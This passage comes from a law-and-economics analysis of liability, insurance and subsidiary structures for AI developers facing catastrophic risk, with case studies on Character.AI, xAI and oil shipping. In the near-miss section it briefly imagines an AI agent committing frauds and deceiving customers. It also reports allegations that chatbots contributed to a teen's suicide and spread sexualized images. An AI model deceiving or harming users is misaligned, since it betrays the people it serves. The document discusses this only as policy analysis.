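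Trout concludes that a shortage of assets is not the main reason AI companies take too little care, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite a year earlier. He gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders and the difficulty of profiting from safety research that rivals can copy. He guesses, from intuition rather than evidence, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

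The prospect of losing future profits better supports Ramakrishnan's conclusion. Suppose the developer in his example has $5 billion that victims can seize, but its owners would lose a company worth $60 billion if it went bankrupt. Under strict liability, they would count 0.1% × $60 billion, or $60 million, as the expected loss under the comprehensive program, for a total cost of $260 million. The total would be $350 million for the advanced program and $610 million for the basic one, so they would choose the comprehensive program even though victims could collect only a fraction of the harm. Highly valued labs may therefore have more reason to avoid a catastrophe than their assets suggest, although they still have little reason to prefer a $1 trillion disaster to a $5 trillion one.

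### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay more for smaller accidents, because they could not pay the full damages for a catastrophe. If a model caused a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to account for that risk. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money.

Suppose that in Ramakrishnan's example such near misses are 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. With the comprehensive program, the chance of the catastrophe is 0.1% and the chance of a near miss is 10%. The developer could pay only $5 billion of the $200 billion, so it ignores 0.1% × $195 billion, or $195 million, of expected harm. Punitive damages of $1.95 billion for a near miss would add that $195 million to its expected costs. With the advanced program, the chance of a near miss would be 50%, so expected punitive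 damages would be $975 million. Each program would then cost the developer what it costs society, and the developer would choose the comprehensive one.

This works only if near misses are much more likely than the catastrophe. If they were 10 times as likely, the award would have to be $19.5 billion, which the developer could not pay either. Because the developer has only $5 billion in assets, near misses would have to be at least 39 times as likely.

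Judges and juries would also have to estimate that ratio. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that they could do so consistently, or that every uninsurable risk has a smaller accident that reliably accompanies it. He warns that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. A company facing such unpredictable awards might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety research.

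A more serious objection is that the developer could reduce the number of near misses that anyone notices without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train an agent to stop committing the small frauds that customers report without fixing whatever made it willing to deceive people. If it halved the recognized near misses this way under the comprehensive program, it would save $97.5 million in expected damages without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Its engineers would also lose a warning. The rule could then be counterproductive, because without punitive damages they might have studied those frauds and found the underlying fault.

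Laws that require companies to report safety incidents, such as SB 53, would make hiding an incident riskier. But they help only if the company recognizes the incident and the law covers it.

### Compulsory insurance

Companies that cannot pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full coverage, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would not otherwise have to bear. Shavell concludes that a company that cares only about its average profit will not buy coverage unless a law requires it.

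Insurance works best if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering that chance by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100. If he has to carry $500,000 of coverage and the insurer bases the price on his level of care, the same precaution cuts his premium by $500. But if the insurer cannot observe his care, the premium stays the same, and insurance can make him less careful because someone else will pay for the harm.

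Governments could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. This keeps out companies with the least to lose and does not weaken the incentive to take care, but Shavell points out that it also excludes some people whose activity would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance can exclude them too if they cannot afford the premium.

An insurer can easily see whether a developer has published a model's weights. Suppose the developer with $200 million must buy another $800 million of coverage, and the insurer charges the expected cost of claims. If victims can always trace the harm, the premium and the developer's own expected liability together come to $10 million for hosting and $20 million for open release, which restores the full $10 million incentive to host.

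But insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, which exclude harm that nobody can trace. Under strict liability, with the earlier tracing rates of 80% for a hosted model and 20% for an open one, an uninsured developer with $200 million has an expected liability of $1.6 million for hosting and $0.8 million for open release. With the extra $800 million of coverage, it bears $8 million for hosting and $4 million for open release. Because harm from the open model is harder to trace, insurance would increase the advantage that liability gives to this riskier option from $0.8 million to $4 million.

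#### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business policies may cover some small accidents involving AI, but according to Trout's 2025 article, they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also cap the payment on any single claim. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks more broadly. If a law required coverage but allowed such exclusions, developers would pay premiums and still be unable to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

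Trout would therefore require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance, but each would need about $2 billion or more in coverage for named catastrophes, which insurers could not exclude. He would not let a large company meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Insurers told him that a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payment each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of coverage. He expects that no insurer would volunteer to cover much more than $500 million.

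His solution is to encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make existing insurers provide joint coverage if the companies don't. The nuclear industry has both kinds of arrangement. American Nuclear Insurers, which pools coverage from several insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and uses their ratings to set premiums. Plant operators also have their own mutual, which requires them to join an industry body that does further inspections. But American Nuclear Insurers already covered operators' liability when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, and the operators formed their mutual and the inspection body only afterward.

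Insurance pricing alone would not do much at the level of coverage Trout proposes. With $2 billion of accurately priced insurance on top of its $5 billion in assets, the developer in Ramakrishnan's example would face costs of $80 million with the basic program and $85 million with the advanced one, so it would still choose the basic program. With $20 billion of insurance, it would choose the advanced program but not the comprehensive one. The case for Trout's plan therefore depends on insurers inspecting companies and refusing to cover those that skip precautions. Critics doubt that insurers know enough about AI to do this well. Some insurers in other fields have also helped customers avoid liability, for example by having lawyers limit what the customers put in writing.

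An earlier proposal, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), combined compulsory insurance with a cap on liability and a rule that only the original developer could be sued for a catastrophe. Trout argued that a cap far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, and that a lower cap would keep premiums affordable. Having a single defendant would also simplify claims. But companies that adapt a model for hospitals or banks would have less reason to take care, even where they could prevent an accident more cheaply than the developer.

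### Sharing the loss across the industry

Friedman would make the other frontier AI companies pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each would owe a share based on its own riskiness, which a formula could estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. State funds that pay the customers of failed insurers work in a similar way.

Making the rest of the industry liable is mainly meant to give companies a reason to watch one another. In Ramakrishnan's example, the other companies would owe $195 billion if the catastrophe occurred. Their expected liability would be $1.95 billion if the developer used the basic program and $195 million if it used the comprehensive one. The upgrade would therefore save them an expected $1.755 billion. Since it costs $190 million, they could pay for it themselves and still expect to save $1.565 billion.

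One concern is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. To limit it, Friedman would prefer to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals pay the rest. The company would then have as much to lose as it does today, and its rivals would bear the unpaid cost instead of the victims. This keeps the rule from making the company less careful, but gives it no direct reason to be more careful. Because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important safety advance, Friedman also considers having the rivals pay earlier. That would require other protections against moral hazard, such as making the responsible company repay its rivals over time.

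Experience with nuclear power suggests that companies may be slow to watch one another. Since 1975, American nuclear operators have had to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it happens. According to Trout's 2025 article, they did not create an effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island. AI companies would also have to show rivals their safety work, and a powerful company could use inspections to slow down a competitor. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that companies can cooperate on safety, but the exemption would also make such abuse harder to challenge.

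Friedman acknowledges that shared liability also has little effect if courts rarely hold the responsible company liable. If nobody can trace an attack to an open model, there is no unpaid judgment for the industry to share. A catastrophe that left every surviving lab with a huge bill could also bring several of them close to bankruptcy at once. Their owners would then be most tempted to gamble.

### Government insurance

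Governments already bear much of the risk above the limits of private insurance, because they usually have to help victims and may rescue an important industry. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that governments charge developers a fee each time they train a model above a certain size, and cover catastrophic losses in return. In Ramakrishnan's example, an accurate fee for the uncollectible $195 billion would be $1.95 billion with the basic program and $195 million with the comprehensive one, a saving that would more than justify the comprehensive program.

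The risk is hard to estimate, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay bonuses for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as most other respondents answer honestly. Because developers would want lower fees, he suggests ignoring a company's own answer when setting its fee and fining companies that coordinate their answers. The fees could support safety research, with the government contributing more to projects that many developers chose to fund.

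Governments have seldom priced such risks well. Trout notes that the United States once charged nuclear plants a fee based only on their maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run them more safely. His own proposal could repeat the mistake if it relied too heavily on the computing power used in training. Two developers that used the same amount of computing power would pay the same fee, even if one tested its model thoroughly and kept it on its own servers while the other did little testing and published the weights.

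A fee that reflected these differences would have an advantage over every kind of liability, because the developer would pay before any harm occurred. The government could charge more for open release if it was riskier, whether or not victims could identify the model. The government would also have to consider the benefits of open release, or the fee would discourage some releases that are good for society. No government could pay compensation for a disaster that threatened human survival either, so in that case the fee would only be a tax on the risk.

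## Can a developer put its riskiest releases in a separate company?

A wealthy developer can keep little at stake in a particular release through asset partitioning, which means dividing a business into separate legal entities so that claims against one cannot reach the assets of another. The developer can publish the model through a subsidiary that has too few assets to pay a large judgment, making the subsidiary judgment-proof while protecting the parent company's assets.

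In the earlier example where victims can always trace the harm, open release has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of it, so the main company's expected liability is $20 million if it publishes the weights. It could instead spend $1 million setting up a subsidiary, give it $50 million and have it publish them. Victims could then collect at most $50 million, so expected liability would fall to 2% × $50 million, or $1 million. The arrangement would cost $2 million in all, compared with $10 million of expected liability if the main company hosts the model. Open release also saves $5 million on servers, so publishing through the subsidiary would leave the developer $13 million better off than hosting. The expected harm would still be $20 million, and other people would bear $19 million of it.

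A subsidiary could also offer hosted access, and its expected liability would be only $0.5 million. The effect on the release decision therefore depends on which kinds of release the developer can put in a subsidiary. The costs below include expected liability and the $1 million for setting up a subsidiary, if the developer uses one.

| Releases the developer can put in a subsidiary | Cost of hosted access | Cost of open release | Developers choose open release if it |
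|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 million | $20 million | saves more than $10 million |
| Both | $1.5 million | $2 million | saves more than $0.5 million |
| Only open release | $10 million | $2 million | saves anything, or costs less than $8 million extra |

If the developer can put both hosting and open release in separate companies, liability deters almost nothing, though it still gives the developer a slight incentive to host. If only open release is easy to separate, liability has the perverse effect of encouraging it. For example, a developer that would lose $6 million by publishing a model instead of hosting it would host the model if there were no liability, but would publish it through a subsidiary if there were.

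An open release is probably easier to put in a separate company than a hosted service. Once the weights are public, the subsidiary needs no servers or customers and hardly any staff. A hosted service needs chips, engineers and a trusted name for as long as it runs, and business customers may insist that the parent company guarantee their contracts.

### Limited liability and entity shielding

The subsidiary protects its parent through limited liability, the rule that a company's owners do not have to pay its debts. If the parent put in $50 million and the subsidiary owes $1 billion, the parent loses only the $50 million. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) argues that the reverse protection, called entity shielding, is more important both historically and economically. Entity shielding protects a company's assets from its owners' creditors. If the parent causes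 a disaster, its victims can seize its shares in a subsidiary, but the subsidiary's own creditors have first claim on what the subsidiary owns. A bank can therefore lend to the subsidiary, for example, without investigating the whole group.

A company can also keep a dangerous activity and move its valuable assets into a separate company. *The Death of Liability* (LoPucki, 1996) gives the example of a manufacturer that sells on credit. The manufacturer creates a finance subsidiary, which borrows from a bank to buy the customers' unpaid bills from it. The manufacturer then pays that cash to its shareholders. If a defective product later injures people, they can take the manufacturer's shares in the subsidiary, but the bank collects from the subsidiary first and may leave nothing for them.

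An AI developer could do the same with its chips. Suppose its only assets are chips worth $1 billion. It moves them to a subsidiary, which borrows $900 million against them, and the money goes to the developer's shareholders. Victims can then collect only about $100 million, however the developer released its model. Expected liability falls to $1 million for hosted access and $2 million for open release, so choosing hosted access saves the developer $1 million in expected liability rather than $10 million. This makes deterrence much weaker but gives the developer no new reason to release the model openly.

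### Did companies make themselves judgment-proof?

LoPucki, then a law professor at Cornell, predicted that such arrangements would spread until liability no longer worked. He compared the system to a poker game in which players can win without putting their own money in the pot. Computers had made it cheap to keep the records that separate companies need, and he expected businesses to copy competitors that divided themselves this way. He and William Whitford studied the 43 largest bankruptcy reorganizations of the 1980s and found nine in which creditors recovered substantially different shares depending on which company in the group owed them money. Courts often accepted these divisions. One trucking business used one company to hire drivers, another to own the trucks and a third to own the real estate. In 1990 a federal appeals court allowed this and refused to hold the companies with the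 assets liable for the back pay owed to the drivers.

James White of the University of Michigan checked the prediction against financial data on almost all American public companies. In *Corporate judgment proofing* (White, 1998), he looked at secured debt, the ratio of assets to liabilities, and insurance, and found no sign of the predicted trend. He also pointed out that most claims are too small to make judgment-proofing worth the trouble. A drug company might gain from it in a mass tort, but it has ample money for everyday lawsuits.

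Schwarcz, in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999), adds that a company receives money when it sells an asset or borrows against it, so victims are no worse off until the company gives that money away. In the example with the chips, the payment to shareholders hurt victims, not the loan. Such payments can bring taxes, bad publicity, and personal or even criminal liability. Schwarcz accepts that related companies have more reason than strangers to cooperate in avoiding claims, but argues that existing law controls them well enough.

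White's evidence counts heavily against LoPucki's forecast for large public companies in the 1990s. It is less reassuring about AI, because many developers are private and one accident could cost more than a company owns. Schwarcz's argument about costs also applies mainly to a company that strips out assets it already has. The $50 million subsidiary never had other assets to strip out, so its parent can avoid most of those costs.

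Having a subsidiary is still poor evidence that a company wants to escape lawsuits. LoPucki calls limited liability the main reason for creating one, but also lists tradition, local ownership rules and the ease of selling a business that is already separate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Entity Partitioning and Tailored Bankruptcy* (2013) describes several prominent bankruptcies in which the usual explanations did not account for how the company had divided its business.

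### How victims can reach the parent

A court can disregard a subsidiary's separate existence and make the parent pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The Florida test used in *Garcia* has three parts. The owner must have controlled the company so completely that it had no real independence, must have used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and must have injured the plaintiff by doing so. Limiting one's liability is not an improper purpose in itself.

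Giving a company too little money is also rarely enough to make its owners liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had divided his fleet among many small corporations, and New York's highest court would not make him pay for an accident merely because each had so few assets. LoPucki concludes that a careful planner can nearly always keep a company short of money and still protect its owners if nothing else looks wrong. If an AI parent company decided what its subsidiary released and when, a court could weigh that control as well as the lack of money.

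LoPucki cites a study by Robert Thompson of 1,583 published decisions on veil piercing. In tort cases within corporate groups, courts pierced the veil about 26% of the time. If victims of the open model had a 26% chance of collecting the full $1 billion and otherwise collected $50 million, the developer's expected liability would be about $5.9 million. With the setup cost, publishing through the subsidiary would cost $6.9 million, still less than the $10 million for hosting. The two options would cost the same if victims had about a 42% chance of collecting from the parent. The 26% comes from old cases that someone thought worth litigating, so it may overstate the risk for a developer with a well-run subsidiary.

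#### The parent's own negligence

Victims do not need to pierce the corporate veil if the parent itself was careless. A subsidiary with $50 million cannot train a frontier model, so the parent would have to train it, test it and hand over the weights. The parent owes reasonable care to the people whom those acts foreseeably endanger. A subsidiary protects the parent much better when the model is small enough for the subsidiary to develop on its own.

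If publishing the model was reasonable, the parent owes nothing under negligence and gains nothing from a subsidiary. Under a strict liability rule that applies only to the company distributing the model, a subsidiary would save the same parent $18 million after the setup cost. A move from negligence to strict liability could therefore give careful developers a new reason to put risky releases in a separate company.

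The litigation over silicone breast implants shows how the two routes differ. According to LoPucki, a federal court refused in 1993 to disregard the manufacturer Dow Corning's status as a separate company and hold its parent companies liable. Two years later it reopened part of the case to consider whether one parent was liable for a "negligent undertaking," which means taking on safety work for someone else and doing it carelessly.

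Making a parent company liable for the safety work it does for a subsidiary would be a sensible way to hold an AI developer responsible if it mishandled the subsidiary's safety tests. But the rule also gives a parent that wants to avoid that liability a reason to keep its safety staff away from the subsidiary, which may have nobody else qualified to do the work.

#### Transfers, staff and brand

Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors recover property that a debtor transferred to avoid paying them, or transferred for too little in return when it could not afford to. This law is the main legal obstacle to the dividend in the example with the chips. It does little about a subsidiary that had few assets from the start, because there is no transfer to undo. LoPucki adds that even when creditors can use this law, it gives them less than piercing the veil would.

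The practical limits may matter more. If the subsidiary borrows the parent's chips and engineers, victims have evidence that the parent took part. If it uses the parent's name, the parent suffers the bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research that found bad publicity deters companies more than damages do. A new name avoids some of that publicity, but it also removes much of the benefit for a company that publishes a model to promote its other products.

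### Google and Character.AI

The dispute over Character.AI concerned two companies, neither of which was ever a subsidiary of the other. As the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized Garcia's allegations, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA, which Google refused to release publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched its app about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing, including specialized chips, in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model. Google also rehired both founders and hired several of the startup's key employees.

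Garcia alleged that the founders had formed the company to bypass Google's safety rules and protect its brand, and that the 2024 deal left behind "a shell of a company." The plaintiffs in a related Texas case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), went further and alleged that the two founders had agreed with Google to leave temporarily, build the technology outside its rules and then bring it back. They made this claim "upon information and belief," which means they did not yet have direct proof.

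A Google spokesperson said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google did not create, design or manage any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Character.AI also said the companies had no ongoing relationship. Garcia's son had died before the 2024 deal.

The Texas complaint also contains other explanations. Shazeer had said he couldn't "do anything fun" with language models at Google and wanted to speed up the technology's development. The plaintiffs thought companies probably used deals like the one in 2024 to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and compared it to Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI and Amazon's with Adept AI. Even by the plaintiffs' account, Google held back its own chatbot because of its safety policies and brand. The case is therefore weak evidence that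 fear of liability moved a risky product into a smaller company.

Garcia's case is better evidence of how courts might treat such a structure. Veil piercing came up only for the founders, who argued that a Florida court had no authority over them. The judge let Garcia gather evidence that they and the company were effectively one, but did not decide whether they were.

Garcia's claims against Google relied on what Google itself had allegedly done. The court accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, since she alleged that it had contributed technology and that the app could not have existed without its chips. The court also allowed a claim for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Google's help could count as substantial because it had allegedly tailored its services to the startup, whereas ordinary services open to everyone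 would not have counted. On knowledge, the court pointed to Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that evidence of later safety improvements could have reversed that conclusion. Garcia added detail to this claim in July 2025, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

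The court said in its ruling that Google would not have supplied a component if the startup had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. A developer that posts its weights and has no further contact with the businesses that use them could cite this in its defense. The analogy is imperfect, because published weights can run inside the finished product, while a published method only helps someone build one.

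The Texas complaint also alleges that the startup's investors made a 250% return on the 2024 deal. If most of the $2.7 billion went to them, the company would have less money to compensate later victims, whatever the purpose of the deal.

### xAI and SpaceX

In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, his AI developer, in a deal that valued the two together at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary rather than merging the businesses. This keeps xAI's debts, legal liabilities and contracts separate from SpaceX's, according to *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star. The separation had some value because xAI had large debts and faced regulatory scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that it owed billions of dollars and that regulators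 were examining sexualized images its chatbot had spread.

The lawyer Gary Simon told Reuters that shielding shareholders from liability is a key reason to buy a company through a triangular merger, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* (2026). But the structure is common and also saves tax. In March, TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) warned that all information about how the SpaceX-xAI deal worked was still indirect or speculative.

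People harmed by xAI's models had no claim on SpaceX's assets before the purchase, so keeping xAI as a separate company did not make it harder for them to collect. A full merger would have given them a claim on those assets, and far more to collect. Trout counted Musk's wealth as a reason to think xAI could pay a large bill, but limited liability normally lets Musk decide whether to put his own money toward it.

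SpaceX, xAI's parent company, could still be liable for its own acts if it supplied computing power for a dangerous model or directed the model's release. The four nonprofits' suit against SpaceX and other AI companies does not seek damages, so it will not settle whether people harmed by xAI can collect from SpaceX.

### Do AI laws count affiliates?

A large developer cannot escape the stricter duties in California's SB 53 by moving its frontier work into a small subsidiary, because the act's revenue threshold includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

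SB 53's computing threshold applies to whoever trained the model and does not mention affiliates. Two sister companies that each did half the training could argue, though weakly, that neither had crossed the threshold, because the act measures the computing power that went into the model. A subsidiary that only publishes a model its parent trained is probably not a frontier developer, though the parent still is. The EU's AI Act avoids most of these problems by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whatever the provider's revenue.

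SB 53's affiliate rule doesn't cover an independent startup, even if a large company lends it money and rents chips to it. The rule only determines which frontier developers have the act's extra duties for large companies, such as publishing a safety framework, and does not make a parent company pay the people its subsidiary harms.

### Ways to make someone else pay

The simplest remedy is to make parent companies liable for whatever their subsidiaries cannot pay. In the example, this would restore the full $20 million of expected liability for open release. Limited liability is usually defended as a way to protect small, passive investors. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi point out in *Towards a Legal Theory of the Firm* that this defense is much weaker when the owner is another corporation. Countries already differ considerably in how far they protect parent companies from their subsidiaries'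 liabilities.

A rule based on ownership would not have covered Google, which held only a convertible note. It could also encourage a developer to sell a risky project to an outside startup, which might have less money and less help with safety than a subsidiary would. If the rule depended on control instead, courts would have to decide how much influence makes a lender or chip supplier a parent.

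Unlimited shareholder liability, which Hansmann and Kraakman argued for in 1991, would also apply to independent startups. If each shareholder owed a proportional share of the unpaid harm, a fund with 20% of a $50 million startup would owe $190 million of the $950 million left unpaid after a $1 billion disaster. The fund would have good reason to ask about safety before investing. LoPucki expected investors to avoid the rule by holding shares through trusts or foreign owners. The rule could also deter small shareholders who have no influence over the company. *Incorporating Responsibility*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes protecting them by making the state that incorporated the company responsible for its unpaid harm. States would then have a reason to be careful about which AI companies they incorporated.

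Lawmakers could also require any company that releases a powerful model to hold a minimum amount of assets. Publishing through the subsidiary would stop being cheaper than hosting once the subsidiary had to hold $450 million. A developer that saves $5 million by publishing would choose hosting only if the requirement exceeded $700 million. This remedy doesn't depend on who owns or controls the company, so it works equally well against subsidiaries and startups. It would also stop most nonprofits from releasing such models, even beneficial ones.

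The subsidiary's assets must also be available to pay victims. A subsidiary could hold $700 million in chips but owe a bank $650 million secured by them, leaving at most $50 million of their value for victims. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) analyzes how companies borrow to shield their assets from future victims. In its model, paying victims before lenders stops the excessive borrowing but leaves the company with poor incentives to take care, and making lenders liable is worse. The best of the rules it compares lets a company promise lenders first claim only up to a limit, and ranks any further debt behind the victims. Insurance could replace some of the required assets, but not if it came from a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that insurer would be another thinly funded company within the group.

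Officers are already personally liable to some extent, because people who commit a tort at work are liable for it even if they acted for a company. The plaintiffs in both Character.AI cases sued the founders for designing much of the model themselves. An officer's own money is rarely enough to compensate the victims of a disaster, but the Texas complaint estimates that Shazeer made between $750 million and $1 billion from the 2024 deal. A founder with $500 million at stake would face an expected loss of $10 million from the open release, ten times the subsidiary's.

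Most officers have far less, and a company can promise to cover their legal costs or buy insurance for them. Without that protection, an officer might block a release that would benefit the public, because the benefits would go mainly to other people while the officer could lose their house in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could limit this problem by holding officers liable only when they knowingly used a thinly funded company to avoid paying for a serious danger. Plaintiffs would then have to prove motive, which remains uncertain from the public record on Character.AI and xAI.

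## Did firms in other industries shift risk to small companies when liability rose?

Oil, chemicals and other hazardous industries offer better evidence than Character.AI and xAI, which would be weak evidence even if their motives were clear. Liability rules in those industries changed at known times or differed between states, and economists could measure what companies did. To demonstrate a perverse effect, a study must show that heavier liability moved dangerous work to companies that could not pay damages, and that total harm then rose.

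### Small companies in hazardous industries

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) provides the best-known evidence that companies evade liability by shifting risk to small companies. It covers hazards such as workplace exposure to carcinogens, where disease appears long after the exposure and the damages are large. A big company that does the hazardous work itself may still be in business, with plenty of assets, when sick workers sue. A small company hired to do the work may have closed by then.

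Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made it more attractive for firms to shift risk to small companies. Ringleb and Wiggins linked the new rules to a substantial change in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20%, a figure Brooks (2002) quotes in *Liability and Organizational Choice*.

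The estimate is less reliable than its fame suggests. The economist Judson Boomhower argues in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) that comparisons across industries can mix the effect of liability with the effects of other differences between them. For example, the 1970s also brought new federal rules on workplace safety and pollution. New firms can also enter an industry for reasons other than escaping claims. If liability makes large-scale production more expensive, small firms gain an advantage even when all of them can pay claims. The estimate also counts companies, so it doesn't measure whether more workers became ill.

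Brooks describes two other studies that support the same conclusion. Barney and colleagues found that companies facing more liability for employees' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to outsource stages of production. Rebitzer found that large petrochemical companies commonly hired contractors to train and supervise some workers, even though the companies were often better placed to do it themselves. Rebitzer's finding is more worrying for AI, because a developer that kept its safety staff away from a subsidiary to avoid liability would be doing much the same thing.

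### Who carried the oil after the Exxon Valdez spill?

The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal limits on liability for spills (one of them from $250,000 to $10 million) and let states set their own rules. Twenty of the 23 coastal states did not limit what a company could owe. Tanker owners warned that responsible carriers would leave American waters to companies with one old ship and few assets, and President Bush expressed a similar concern when he signed the act.

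Brooks found instead that large oil companies carried a greater share of crude oil after liability rose. He used Army Corps of Engineers records of shipments between American ports to calculate the share carried on ships operated by about 20 of the largest oil companies. That share had stayed between 27% and 29% since 1982, then jumped from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and was about 67% in 1996. Large oil companies shipped 114% more crude by tanker in the United States in 1990. In the United Kingdom, where liability had not changed much, they shipped 12% more that year, and the amount then fell back.

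Brooks explains this with a model in which an oil company can ship its own oil or hire a carrier that cannot fully pay for a spill. In his example, a spill costs $1 billion. The oil company would spend $10 million on safety, leaving a 1% chance of a spill. The carrier has only $500 million to lose, so it would spend $2 million and leave a 2% chance. Hiring the carrier saves the oil company money only if there is less than a 70% chance that the oil company will have to pay whatever the carrier cannot. If the cost of a spill doubles to $2 billion, that threshold falls to about 57%.

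Brooks concludes from this that raising the damages discourages contracting out whenever the oil company might be held responsible. His numbers don't support a claim that general. However large the spill, the chance of being held responsible must be at least 50% before contracting out stops saving the company money, because the carrier has only twice as many spills and a company that pays for fewer than half of them still saves money. If the company were held responsible 26% of the time, the rate at which courts pierced the corporate veil in tort cases within corporate groups, doubling the cost of a spill would raise its gain from hiring the carrier from $4.4 million to $9.2 million.

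The oil companies' behavior therefore makes sense only if they thought they would probably suffer for a carrier's spill, and they had reasons to think so. Florida could charge the cargo's owner for cleanup costs that the shipowner did not pay. A New York court held that a broker could be strictly liable for a spill even though it had neither owned nor delivered the oil. A spill could also hurt a company's reputation. Exxon spent $2 billion to protect its image after the Valdez accident, according to its insurer, Lloyd's of London. Brooks acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of this wider responsibility from that of higher damages.

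Brooks's data also leave room for doubt. The large companies' share more than doubled in the year the act passed, although the act became law only in August, and these companies still owned about 30% of the American tanker fleet in 1991. They may have chartered more ships, but a change in how companies reported who operated a voyage could also explain the jump. Brooks got similar results with other lists of large companies, but that does not rule out a reporting change.

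The industry's structure also changed. Several large companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, which Brooks counts as part of the large companies. Exxon's took the name SeaRiver, though Exxon denied trying to avoid liability. Texaco removed its name from 31 tankers, and Ashland sold its Great Lakes tankers. Shipowners could also delay the new requirement to prove they could pay for a spill. If they changed a ship's operator before the deadline, they could keep the old, weaker requirement for another three years. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 applications a month, but in December 1994 it received 615.

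Spills from tankers and barges fell 38%, from 706 in 1990 to 435 in 1996. Crude shipments fell 27% over the same period, new tankers needed double hulls, and oil companies more strictly inspected the ships they hired. Liability may have contributed to the drop in spills, but Brooks's figures cannot show how much.

### Strict liability and toxic releases

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) is the study closest to the choice lawmakers face over AI, because it concerns strict liability as an alternative to negligence. Some states made polluters strictly liable under their own versions of Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic sites. Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made accidental releases of pollution less frequent and less severe. But they linked smaller firms to more releases in the states with strict liability.

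Large companies might have handed their riskiest processes to small ones, as Ringleb and Wiggins describe, or small firms might have ignored the rule because they could never pay the damages. These explanations are hard to distinguish by comparing states. States also choose their own laws, so a state with many careless small plants might adopt strict liability because of their spills. The study does suggest that strict liability reduced pollution overall, even if small firms undid part of the improvement.

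### What subsidiaries did after *Bestfoods*

Superfund also let economists measure what happens when courts protect a parent company from a subsidiary's liabilities. The law lets the federal government make the companies responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up, which costs an average of $43 million for sites on the federal priority list. Courts in some regions had made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had directly operated the site. The ruling gave parents new protection in those regions but changed little where courts already took the narrower view.

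Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions, including plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic pollution of the ground by about 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. In Shavell's terms, the plants' level of care fell, but their level of activity, as reflected in output and employment, did not measurably change.

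The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were already close to insolvency. Theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Parents near financial distress also accounted for much of the increase, which fits the idea that a company near ruin takes more risks with other people's safety. However, Akey and Appel cite several studies of other settings that found no such tendency.

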